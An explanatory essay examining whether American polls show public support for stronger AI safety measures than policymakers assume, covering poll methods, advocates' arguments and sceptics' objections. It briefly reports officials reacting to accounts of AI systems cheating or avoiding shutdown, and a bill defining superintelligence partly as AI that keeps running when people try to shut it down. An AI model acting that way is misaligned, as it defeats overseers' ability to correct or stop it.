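# Does the public support stronger AI measures than policymakers assume?

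## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Advocates of AI safety work to stop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing large-scale harm or slipping out of human control. They often cite opinion polls to argue that the public would accept much stronger measures on AI than politicians suppose, including slower development of the technology. Most of the polling is American, as is most of the debate over it. That debate has become more pressing since the midterm elections of November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress, which has several rival AI bills before it.

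A compact version of the argument is the Center for AI Policy's *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* (2024), a post by an American group that pressed for AI safety legislation. Its main evidence is historical. Majorities told pollsters that they favoured legal marijuana, term limits and universal health insurance years before politicians began to turn those ideas into bills, and the Center thought AI safety law was in the same position. The claim bundles together three statements:

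1. Majorities of the public favour stronger measures on AI than those on offer.
2. Policymakers believe otherwise.
3. Advocates can therefore ask for more, and expect to get it.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A senator may read the polls accurately and still vote against mandatory safety testing, because she thinks it would give China an advantage or because she doubts that anyone will vote against her over it. Another poll would not change her vote. Or legislators may underestimate public support, learn that they were wrong, and still pass no law, for reasons that have little to do with opinion. Lau and colleagues give an example from November 2026, when some incoming committee chairs were reportedly lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would reduce their own committees' jurisdiction.

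The Center's own examples show that a policy can lead in the polls for decades without becoming law. Congress has enacted neither universal health insurance nor term limits for its members. The Center partly concedes this when it adds that advocates need time and effort to turn opinions into political demands, which is a much weaker claim than that people can expect to get what they ask for.

Ignoring public opinion is different from misjudging it. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) argue that the public's views have received less attention than those of experts and elites, and suggest that this may be a strategic error as well as a democratic one. But a legislator who has never looked at a poll on AI may have no belief about public opinion to correct. The claim that policymakers underestimate public support for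 stronger AI measures therefore needs evidence of what policymakers believe. Political scientists look for such evidence by comparing politicians' guesses about public opinion with survey results, and they call the measured error elite misperception.

### The Overton window

Advocates often put their case in terms of the Overton window, the range of policies that a politician can back at a given time without seeming extreme. Joseph Overton, a senior vice president at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan, devised the idea in the mid-1990s. He had to explain to possible donors how an organisation that neither campaigns in elections nor votes on bills could affect policy. According to the Mackinac Center (2025), he arranged the options on any issue from the least government interference to the most, and observed that only part of that range is politically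 feasible at any moment. Research and persuasion can change which part is feasible. Overton called it the Window of Political Possibilities, and his colleagues renamed it after his death in 2003.

The Center's standard illustration is schooling. At one end of the line the government has no role, and at the other every child must attend a federally controlled school. Virtually no American politician supports either. Tax-funded district schools, independent charter schools and regulated private schools fall in between, and all have open supporters. The window can also move. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter, when American society was fairly lenient about drunk driving. After decades of lobbying, every state has tough penalties, and a politician who proposed weakening them would be in trouble.

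The Overton window differs from majority support in at least two ways, although the Mackinac Center's phrase "widely accepted throughout society" can blur the distinction. First, people can accept a policy as legitimate without preferring it, which is why the window on schooling holds several competing arrangements at once. Second, politicians' beliefs about public opinion limit what they will support. The Center says they back only policies "that they believe do not hurt their electoral chances", and the introduction to an episode of its podcast describes them as bound by what is popular "or at least their sense of what is popular". The advocates' argument depends on the possibility that politicians misjudge what is popular and so stay within a narrower range than voters would allow.

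A politician can know that a policy is popular and still be afraid to back it, because elections, unlike polls, give some opinions more weight than others. Suppose that 70% of voters like a proposal but would never change their vote over it, while 10% hate it and would. A cautious politician would not back that proposal. The issue has low salience for the 70%. Salience means how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, especially when they vote.

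A president can evidently also champion an unpopular policy for a long time if few people base their vote on it. Polls have found little voter support for preemption, a federal law or order that stops US states from making their own AI rules. Yet Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) lists several attempts at it: a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate struck from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws, and a March 2026 White House proposal for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard.

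For advocates, the distinction determines what to do next. If politicians have simply misread the public, the easy remedy is to show them the polls. If people like an idea only loosely, as they like many ideas a pollster reads out to them, the Mackinac Center's advice for policies outside the Overton window applies. It recommends building support slowly, from the ground up, and expects politicians to follow eventually. The Center thinks politicians rarely shift the window themselves by endorsing something beyond it.

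### The range of measures

Overton's scale, which runs from less government interference to more, suits AI policy well. Voluntary commitments, which companies can break without legal penalty, are at the weak end. One of two such federal schemes from 2026 is in the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It requires agencies to design a framework through which developers may choose to give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

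The other scheme is an accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in late September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The controls are voluntary and only "morally binding", so courts cannot enforce them (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

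Binding standards are safety requirements that developers must meet by law, such as testing before release. They range from laws that only make companies publish their safety plans to laws that forbid a release until a regulator approves it. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, falls somewhere in the middle. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and it applies only to developers who use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending proposals by the law firm Crowell & Moring. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Because a standard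 with that power attached can halt a particular project, binding standards partly overlap with the next kind of measure.

A slowdown means development continues at a lower rate. A pause is a temporary halt to the development of AI systems more capable than today's. A ban legally prohibits building some class of AI system, with or without a condition for lifting it. Most proposed bans cover superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks.

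Politicians and pollsters often mix these terms. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would ban the release of superintelligence and also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes, among other criteria, the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured computer systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. A system could plausibly do all of that and still fall well short of outperforming people at nearly everything. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) offered voters an "outright ban" that would have barred systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which is effectively a pause.

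As of early December 2026, US federal policy contains only the voluntary commitments. Binding standards for developers of the most capable models, a pause and a ban are all bills or announced plans, and Congress has passed none of them. States have begun to legislate (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

"Stronger measures than those on offer" can mean stronger than current federal law or stronger than the boldest bills in Congress. Almost any legal requirement would be stronger than current law, so majority support for compulsory testing is enough to make the claim true in the first sense. In the second sense, the claim is true only if a majority supports something close to a halt. Advocates who cite support for testing as though it were support for a pause are switching from the first sense to the second without saying so.

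### How a poll is made

Pollsters estimate what a large population thinks by questioning perhaps a thousand of its members. The classic method is a random sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, for instance because the pollster draws addresses by lot. Random samples are slow and expensive, so many polls on AI instead use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, usually for a small reward. Nobody knows the chance that a given person ends up in such a panel.

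The AI Policy Institute's survey of June 2026 is a fair example. Over two days, the Institute questioned 1,007 people through opt-in panels supplied by Cint Exchange. All were likely voters, so the results do not describe all adults. The Institute then weighted the answers, counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matched the electorate on gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 vote. If people over 65 make up 20% of a sample and 28% of voters, each of them counts 1.4 times. The Institute also gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who click without reading.

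Weighting corrects only for the characteristics the pollster weights by. People who regularly answer online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, or more tired of it, and weighting by age and education would not remove that difference. This could bias a poll about AI, though it isn't obvious in which direction.

The margin of error covers something narrower, the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the usual margin is

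1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and about 95 samples in 100 would land within that distance of the true share. The margin is widest when *p* is one half. With 1,007 people it comes to 3.1 percentage points. The Institute reports 4.2, most likely because uneven weights make a sample less informative than its headcount suggests; 4.2 points is what a random sample of about 540 people would give. Smaller groups fare worse. The survey had roughly 339 Republicans, for whom the simple formula gives 5.3 points and the same allowance for weighting about 7, so a difference of a few points between the parties may be chance. With an opt-in panel even these figures rest on the assumption that the weighted panel behaves like a random sample. And no margin of error takes in the effect of the wording, though Dreksler and colleagues warn that simple differences in terminology can produce vastly different answers.

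They also point out that the United States has no comprehensive, long-running survey of attitudes to AI that repeats the same questions. Much of the evidence therefore comes from separate polls that ask different questions and are often run on behalf of a cause. Whoever pays for a poll chooses its subjects, wording, timing and headline figure, and can leave unwelcome results unpublished. The AI Policy Institute, which supplies many of the figures that advocates cite, describes its research as independent. TIME magazine describes the institute as a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. Industry groups that commission polls also have their own interests.

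A sponsored poll can still be accurate, and a sponsor can take steps to earn trust. The AI Policy Institute publishes the full wording of its questions and a breakdown of answers by group, so anyone can check how it reached a headline figure. In 2024 it also ran a poll jointly with an economist who opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Involving an opponent is a better safeguard than promising neutrality. The Institute still wrote the announcement, though, which it titled *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* (2024).

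## Why advocates say the public is ahead of politicians

Much of the advocates' case goes back to one poll from July 2023. YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters online from 18 to 21 July for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which used the results to announce its launch. According to AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, 72% preferred to slow down AI development and 8% to speed it up. Among the same voters, 62% were mainly concerned about AI, 21% were mainly excited, and 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate it.

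The numbers first appeared in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), which stressed how rarely American voters of both parties agree on new federal regulation. Similar reports followed, including the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* and The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. The Hill reported that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. A writer at Vox, who had published a long argument for slowing AI down five months earlier, hoped the figures would embolden policymakers to act.

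Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, offered an interpretation that has lasted. He wrote in his newsletter that the figures "appear to show a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion", with ordinary people much more cautious about the technology. He was right to say "appear", because YouGov interviewed only voters and his view of elite opinion was an impression. Vox gave some examples of elite opinion by quoting Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft, who had both warned against losing ground to authoritarian countries, but they are executives with products to sell. The poll is evidence that majorities want stronger measures, but it has no data on what policymakers believe about the public.

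AIPI's launch release described a mission to channel how Americans feel about AI and "pressure lawmakers to take action", and it regretted that the field had no organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion". AIPI reasoned that a large majority for slowing AI gives politicians an incentive to support slowing it, but conceded in the next sentence that AI was a less salient issue than others because its effects so far had been moderate. It therefore knew from the start that this incentive was weak, and seems to have expected it to strengthen as AI spread. Axios added a different caveat, citing an international study by the accounting firm KPMG in which only 49% of Americans were confident that their government could regulate AI, against 86% of Chinese respondents. Support for AI rules therefore doesn't show that people trust the government to write them.

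The source of the well-known 72% to 8% result is also unclear. *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a list of that year's surveys by the research group AI Impacts, gives the wording of two questions from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI). In the first, after reading brief arguments, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose "We should speed up development". In the second, 72% wanted to slow the development and deployment of AI and 12% wanted to do both more quickly. The headline figures seem to combine the 72% from the second question with the 8% from the first. This is a guess, because *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a write-up of the Sentience Institute's polling, gives 72% to 15% for a more detailed version of the question. In November 2026, AIPI's home page still showed the 2023 result, now as 82% who "prefer slowing down" and 8% who prefer the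 opposite.

Every version of the question shows a large majority, but what the majority wants differs between versions. A voter who picks "slowly and deliberately" over "speed up" may be content with the present pace. When the Sentience Institute let people say so in 2023, 49% thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. Its write-up cited this result and AIPI's together as "clear evidence" that the public supports slowing AI.

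The 2023 poll was taken less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, so AIPI's June 2026 survey is a better guide to current opinion. The 2023 figures still matter mainly because advocates with quite different aims have continued to cite them.

### Polls as a case for rules

Two days after its launch, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) published more answers from the same interviews. *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes* reports 64% support and 13% opposition for requiring developers of advanced models to obtain a licence, have the models evaluated for safety and submit to independent audits. Requiring developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it had 65% support and 11% opposition. AIPI wrote that "about half" of voters favoured a legally mandated pause on AI research and a quarter opposed it. AI Impacts gives the exact figures as 49% and 25%. Among the same respondents,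 support for either requirement was thus about 15 points higher than for a pause, and opposition was about half as high.

AIPI adjusted its pitch accordingly. In its first release, it said politicians had an incentive to support "AI slowdown policies". The second release repeated the sentence almost word for word but changed the phrase to "responsible AI policies". AIPI has never settled entirely in one camp, since it later asked voters about an outright ban. But its home page now covers overseeing computing infrastructure and evaluating models before release, which are, or could become, binding standards.

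The Center for AI Policy is more clearly an advocate for rules. It compares AI safety with marijuana, term limits and health insurance to encourage supporters who have watched Congress do nothing. To show that the public already backs AI safety law, it cites a study by KPMG and the University of Queensland and a June 2024 AIPI poll in which voters preferred a careful approach over racing China. The poll is more useful, because legislators who oppose AI rules do cite competition with China. If voters have heard that argument and still prefer caution, legislators who make it can't claim to speak for them.

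The historical comparison is weaker than it looks because the Center chose three ideas that politicians did eventually take up. A fair test would start with every policy that had majority support at some date, including those that were later forgotten, and count how many became bills and how long that took. The comparison also doesn't show that politicians were slow because they misread voters, which the second part of the claim requires.

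Advocates who ask only for rules have broad public support and little opposition, and a poll on testing is the right evidence for a testing bill. It is least clear on this demand, though, that the public is ahead of politicians. Members of both parties have sponsored bills with binding standards, including the FRONTIER Act, and have evidently concluded that the idea is safe to back. Some members of Congress therefore already share the public's view, although Congress as a whole is behind it.

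### Pressure from outside

Holly Elmore, an American campaigner who came to AI from animal welfare, argued in 2023 for a global, indefinite pause in AI development, lasting until it is safe to continue. She thought people worried about AI had put nearly all their effort into technical research and quiet work inside companies and government, and had almost completely neglected the public.

Elmore expected the public to respond because of polling and the record of past advocacy. YouGov found between 58% and 61% in favour of a pause on AI research, depending on the framing, in the week after the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause. Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and found 51%. Elmore also credits advocacy with a part in the abolition of slavery, votes for women, Prohibition and, like the Mackinac Center, tougher attitudes to drunk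 driving. She admits that it is hard to prove what caused a social change. She counts Prohibition as a success for advocacy whether or not it was a good idea, although the United States repealed it after 13 years.

Elmore expects public backing to help because politicians who hear from constituents can pass stronger laws with fewer concessions to industry. Outside organisations need AI companies' permission to test their models, but she thinks that under enough public pressure the companies might ask for the tests. She also counts the time regulation takes as an advantage, unlike most people. American federal agencies take 3.4 years on average to complete an environmental impact assessment, and she would welcome a similar delay if dangerous AI might be five years away.

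Her central idea is a spectrum from the "inside game" to the "outside game". The inside game includes taking a job at an AI company to make it safer or helping officials with the details of a rule, while the outside game includes protests and open letters. She argues that the animal welfare movement has long played both at once. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat, welcomed an investment by the meat producer Tyson Foods in a start-up in that field while the Humane League was campaigning against Tyson. More radical groups break into farms at night. In her experience, the radicals did the moderates no harm and often made it easier for them to get a hearing. AI safety advocates had played the inside game almost exclusively because, until 2023, the subject was outside the Overton window and nothing else was feasible.

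She therefore thinks demanding a pause is useful even if it fails, because it makes licensing and monitoring look moderate and moves the burden of proof onto companies, who would have to show that their systems are safe. She also thinks a pause makes a better slogan than "regulate AI", which could mean almost anything. On this view, people who want rules and people who want a halt are allies even when they disagree, and the polls on a pause help both.

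Elmore says the industry lobby and the lack of anyone pushing the other way hold politicians back, so the remedy is pressure. Her argument would hold even if politicians read the polls perfectly, so the second part of the claim hardly matters to her. She uses polls to support the first part and treats the third, that advocates can get more by asking for more, as something campaigners have to bring about.

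Elmore's argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that support for a limited pause extends to the one she proposes. The YouGov question that AI Impacts records, with 58% in favour and 23% against, concerned a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, whereas Elmore's pause is worldwide and has no end date. People who accept the first might accept the second, but the poll doesn't show it. She also assumes that support would hold once the issue became a political fight, though she acknowledges the risk that it wouldn't. If Donald Trump adopted the slogan "Pause AI", she wrote, his opponents would start to see a pause as his cause and turn against it. She thought AI would become a partisan issue whatever campaigners did, and that a broad coalition could only soften the effect. The agreement between the parties in the 2023 poll, its most impressive result, may have depended on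 neither party having taken up the subject.

### Blunt talk and private agreement

The best-known claim about politicians rather than voters comes from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Soares wants to stop the race to build it. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that people in AI policy undermine their own case by worrying about extinction but talking about more respectable dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons.

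Soares's main anecdote is about a dinner with an elected official, where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested only that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he had a much bigger worry, that AI that improves itself could wipe out humanity, and that the process might begin in as little as three years. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares explains his advice by arguing that listeners notice when a speaker's stated worry is not the real one, that rules against deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop superintelligence, and that there may be too little time to introduce the subject to officials gradually.

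Soares applies the same lesson to SB 1047, the failed California safety bill. He advised the bill's drafters to name the threat of extinction and regulate accordingly. By his summary, the resulting bill more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened it, and the governor then vetoed it. Senator Ted Cruz said that regulation would set the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would protect established technology firms from new competitors. Soares concludes that both men saw red tape threatening an ordinary industry because nobody had told them plainly that AI posed a different kind of danger. A friend who helped write the bill thinks instead that a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares grants that the episode fits both views and doesn't settle which is right.

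His other evidence is the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. He says they approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one pleaded lack of time. The evidence was filtered, since Soares also says that most of the celebrities they wrote to without an introduction never replied and most elected officials declined to comment. The friend from SB 1047 said the endorsements slightly undermined their view of where the Overton window was, but still doubted that blunter language would have worked in 2023.

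This evidence bears only indirectly on the claim that the public is ahead of politicians. Soares reports what some officials think about AI, not what they think the public thinks. He criticizes his fellow advocates for underestimating officials, which is a different misjudgment. One detail is more directly relevant to whether politicians misjudge the public: none of the members of Congress who praised the book to him in private had been willing, when he wrote, to endorse it publicly. Perhaps they thought voters would take them for cranks, which would be the misperception the claim describes. They may equally have feared colleagues, party leaders or donors, or have praised the book over dinner only to be polite. Soares is not in a position to tell which explanation is right, and surveys of officials are a better way to find out.

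Others in AI safety dispute his account. One reply is that officials became more receptive almost entirely because AI got better, and that candour had little to do with it. In 2023, warnings about superintelligence were harder to believe because chatbots made silly mistakes. As the systems improved, the warnings sounded more plausible, and officials who had privately sympathised found it easier to say so.

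Soares replied that he began meeting congressional staff in the summer of 2023, and that their reaction was a large part of why he proposed writing a book. The dinner took place in late 2024, before OpenAI's o3 model and before the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed Washington. He added that officials seem to respond at least as much to reports of AI systems cheating or avoiding shutdown as to gains in ability, and that someone had to show them those reports. The timing rules out the developments of 2025 as the explanation, but not earlier ones such as ChatGPT, which staff had already seen when they met him in the summer of 2023. Nobody compared how similar officials responded to the blunt and hedged versions in the same month, which would settle the question.

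A second reply is that a stricter SB 1047 would have given its opponents more to attack, and it is hard to say who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was tougher. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have. Soares partly conceded this. As he recalled it, he told the drafters that his version was less likely to pass, but would do more good for the public conversation and would matter more if it did pass. That is a respectable argument about changing the Overton window over years, but an advocate who uses Soares's dinners to argue that Congress would pass stronger laws today is claiming more than he does. He says that sympathetic officials in Washington cannot solve the problem until many more join them, in the United States and abroad.

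Officials outside Washington have been less receptive. The head of a French AI safety think tank, who meets officials at international bodies, wrote in 2026 that many of them had never discussed losing control of AI, and that some responded to news of powerful new models by asking whether it was hype. He still recommends speaking frankly, but expects that independent voices will have to repeat the message many times. His experience is hard to reconcile with the claim that officials secretly agree.

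### Polls packaged for lawmakers

*Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo by the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, is the most developed version of the argument. The group wrote it in April to warn that any lawmaker aligned with AI and the big technology companies "is on the wrong side of public opinion". Public Citizen says voters of both parties overwhelmingly oppose the development and deployment of AI, support "aggressive regulation or prohibition", and reject attempts to block state laws.

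The memo draws on 23 surveys, five of them by AIPI, including the one from 2023. The range of pollsters strengthens its case, because Gallup, Pew, Fox News and Quinnipiac University have no stake in AI safety as a cause and their results support the same conclusion as AIPI's. In a September 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Without AIPI's five surveys, the memo's evidence still shows large majorities for regulation.

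The problem is that the memo combines very different questions. Its 23 surveys cover labels on political advertisements, parental controls on chatbots, the use of artists' work in training, self-driving buses, autonomous weapons and the powers of the states, as well as safety rules for advanced AI. Most of the questions are about binding rules on particular uses. The evidence for "prohibition", in the sense of not building advanced AI at all, comes from one survey, by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025. In that survey, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. On "expert-level" AI, 57% rejected development under current conditions, but this included only 17% who thought that nobody should ever develop it and 40% who wanted a halt until developers could show that it was safe and controllable.

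The Future of Life Institute (2025) also added the two groups together in its own analysis, counting both as "not bought in", although one refuses the technology outright and the other sets a condition for accepting it. The total is a fair measure of support for a pause, since both groups would stop work today, but it more than triples the apparent support for a permanent ban. Opposition to the most powerful systems was firmer, but the 30% who said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI were still a minority. AI Impacts had similarly concluded from the 2023 surveys that most people supported a pause on some AI development but did not support a ban on AI.

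Public Citizen also reports, without comment, some findings that fit poorly with its heading that the public "overwhelmingly" opposes AI. In a March 2026 Ipsos survey, 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down, and 76% felt that people need to keep up with its advance. The two answers are compatible with each other if people want AI to slow down but expect that it won't.

The memo's warning to lawmakers depends on an electoral threat, and its only evidence for that threat is one AIPI question from January 2024, in which 76% of voters said they would prefer a local candidate who supports regulating AI. The memo does not address what lawmakers believe voters want. A legislator could already know most of its figures, agree with all of them, and still not act on it.

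## Why sceptics say the polls show less than that

That legislator may be making a sensible bet. Some people who doubt the advocates' reading of the polls work for think tanks that want businesses to adopt AI faster. Others want stricter safety law but think campaigners are going about it badly. These sceptics dispute different parts of the claim, so an advocate who answers one of them hasn't answered the rest.

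### Opinions that don't move votes

In May 2026 the political scientist Andy Hall argued that Americans outside the technology world don't yet care about AI. Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026), a post on an economics blog, reproduces his argument. He starts from a ranking by Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works for Democrats, in which AI came 29th out of 39 issues. He isn't surprised that people give negative answers about AI, because they have felt that way about technology for a while. He says they have disliked social media for ten years, but no meaningful political action followed, despite protests and a shooting at YouTube's headquarters. He expects a real backlash when unemployment rises by about two percentage points and people blame AI.

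People can back a strong measure without thinking much about it. The Rethink Priorities survey that put support for a pause at 51% also estimated that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. So at least 23% of adults, almost half of the pause's supporters, must have backed a pause while worrying little about AI.

Hall can accept that majorities favour stronger measures, but he denies that advocates can expect to get them because of that support. If he is right, politicians are also less likely to have misjudged the public, because they would be correct to think that voters dislike AI but won't act on that dislike.

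He would be wrong if candidates were already gaining or losing many votes over AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) provides some evidence of this, reporting that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, though not the most important issue. But people may vote against a data centre because of its size or its effect on their electricity bills, so their votes don't necessarily reflect a view on safety testing. Blue Rose also found that AI had gained more in importance over the previous year than any other issue.

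Hall says "not yet", so his position could become outdated. Chris McGuire predicts in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, although he calls it a "total nonfactor" in 2024. In a discussion published by The Argument, an American magazine, the election analyst Lakshya Jain compared AI with abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court did so. If Jain is right, a low ranking today is weak evidence of where AI would rank after a shock. Advocates can't control when a shock happens, though, and another speaker feared that only a crisis would make the public care.

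Some researchers who want stronger rules largely accept Hall's diagnosis. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that campaigners must mobilise at least some groups to demand action, and that talking to people directly about extinction won't achieve this, which is roughly the opposite of Soares's advice. A British experiment from March 2026 supports this argument. The Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100 and human extinction scored 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so some did act on their support, but the harms that moved participants most aren't the ones that AI safety groups worry about most.

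Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI and doesn't oppose safety policy, argues in *Seductive Salience* that raising the profile of AI might not help advocates anyway. Politicians who discover a big issue, he says, attach it to the cause they already have. Sanders treats AI as another abuse of corporate power, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, fits it into his campaign against the big technology companies. A bill's chances then depend far more on inflation, or on what voters think of democratic socialism, than on whether it would make AI safer.

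Leicht thinks public anger works well for blocking policies, because a coalition has to agree only on what it dislikes. His example is the defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws. He thinks anger works badly for writing safety law, where a crude version of a good policy may do harm, so he would keep such law out of public attention for as long as possible. He admits that this delays part of the public's say and that the delay worries him deeply. A careful safety law that passed during a loud public fight would count against his view.

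### Questions that create their own majorities

Other sceptics doubt the majority itself. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours rapid adoption of new technology, criticised the Blue Rose report that Hall relied on. One question made respondents choose between helping American workers, even if that limited technology companies' profits, and giving the companies incentives, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objects that this assumes workers can gain only at the companies' expense. It also criticises Blue Rose for testing how far voters moved towards Democrats after seeing an advertisement that claimed AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF says that figure has no credible basis.

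The objection to the workers question is fair, since few people will choose profits over workers when the question is put that way. But ITIF is selective too. It accuses Blue Rose of burying a balanced result, in which 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic. But when another question in Blue Rose's slides asked about AI's long-term effect on society, 18% were optimistic, 39% pessimistic and 29% unsure. ITIF also dismisses a question about superintelligence as a "science-fiction hypothetical", but six months later the president and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence.

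A flawed survey by a Democratic firm is little reason to doubt Gallup's, which also found a large majority for safety rules. A broader objection is that most proposals do well when pollsters present them alone and leave out the cost. People may back an expensive programme until someone mentions the taxes that would pay for it.

In the online debate over Holly Elmore's 2023 case for a pause, someone suggested that advocates should go straight to policymakers because the public was already on their side. Another participant replied that almost half of US adults tell pollsters they support a ban on factory farming. On this view, vaguely agreeing with an idea is very different from actively supporting a specific policy, and what matters is how high an issue ranks when people decide how to vote.

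A survey researcher then argued that the comparison with farming was too harsh on the AI polls. Most respondents eat animal products, so a farming ban would require them to give something up, while an AI pause would not obviously do so. People may also feel social pressure to say they oppose factory farming, whereas a brief check had found no such pressure on questions about an AI pause. The researcher's team had also repeated the farming survey and found support close to 15%.

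High support can be misleading if it drops sharply when someone else asks the question. Support for a farming ban fell by about two thirds, but majority support for an AI pause held up much better. It fell by only seven to ten points between YouGov's polls and the Rethink Priorities survey, which used somewhat more neutral wording and found 25% opposed.

The point about cost has held up less well. Elmore herself expected people to become less willing to pause once they relied on AI and liked using it, and far more people use it now than in 2023. Polls also disagree because people don't all mean the same thing by "AI", according to *What Do People Really Think About AI?* in the newsletter Second Raven. It cites a 2025 Ipsos poll in which Americans split almost evenly on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and a Pew survey from the same year in which 50% were concerned and only 10%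 excited.

These objections challenge the claim that majorities favour stronger measures at all. To answer them, advocates need polls that still show majorities when the questions include the costs and the opponents' best argument, preferably in wording the opponents helped to write.

### Support for rules and not for a halt

Many sceptics accept that the public wants AI regulation but deny that this justifies asking for a pause. Leicht thinks a popular movement for a pause "seems doomed to fail". He gave his reasons in an earlier essay, *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). He says that people who favour AI regulation mostly do so because they worry about jobs, inequality or the environment, or distrust technology companies, rather than because of arguments about losing control of AI. A politician who wants their votes can offer them something on those subjects without restricting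 the most powerful systems.

Leicht compares this with Brexit. The campaign to leave the European Union united many kinds of Eurosceptic behind one policy, but UKIP, the party most identified with leaving, did badly in the years after the referendum. Support for leaving evidently didn't transfer to other aims. AI safety has a further problem, because the right policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have been stuck with an unworkable demand by 2025, and its members might have treated any revision as a betrayal.

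Leicht also answers Elmore's argument that radicals help moderates. He accepts that research on environmental protest supports her, but only where the public can tell the two groups apart. In AI safety, he argues, the same people may fund both, so a protest that goes wrong would also damage the researchers and lobbyists. A movement could even make existing public support less persuasive. Leicht thinks senators rejected the moratorium on state AI laws partly because they believed the opposition was spontaneous. If well-funded groups had organised it, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed it.

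Leicht's account of that vote is also awkward for advocates. If 99 senators responded to public opposition, they can't have been badly wrong about public opinion on that issue, though they may still misjudge it on testing or a pause.

Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* makes a European version of this argument. It says that demand for serious guardrails already exists, but that a total ban would be "bad politics to run on" because people see AI's uses. It adds to Hall's argument by saying that a party can't build a coalition on AI but can easily lose one over it, which would give politicians a reason to be careful even if few people vote on the issue.

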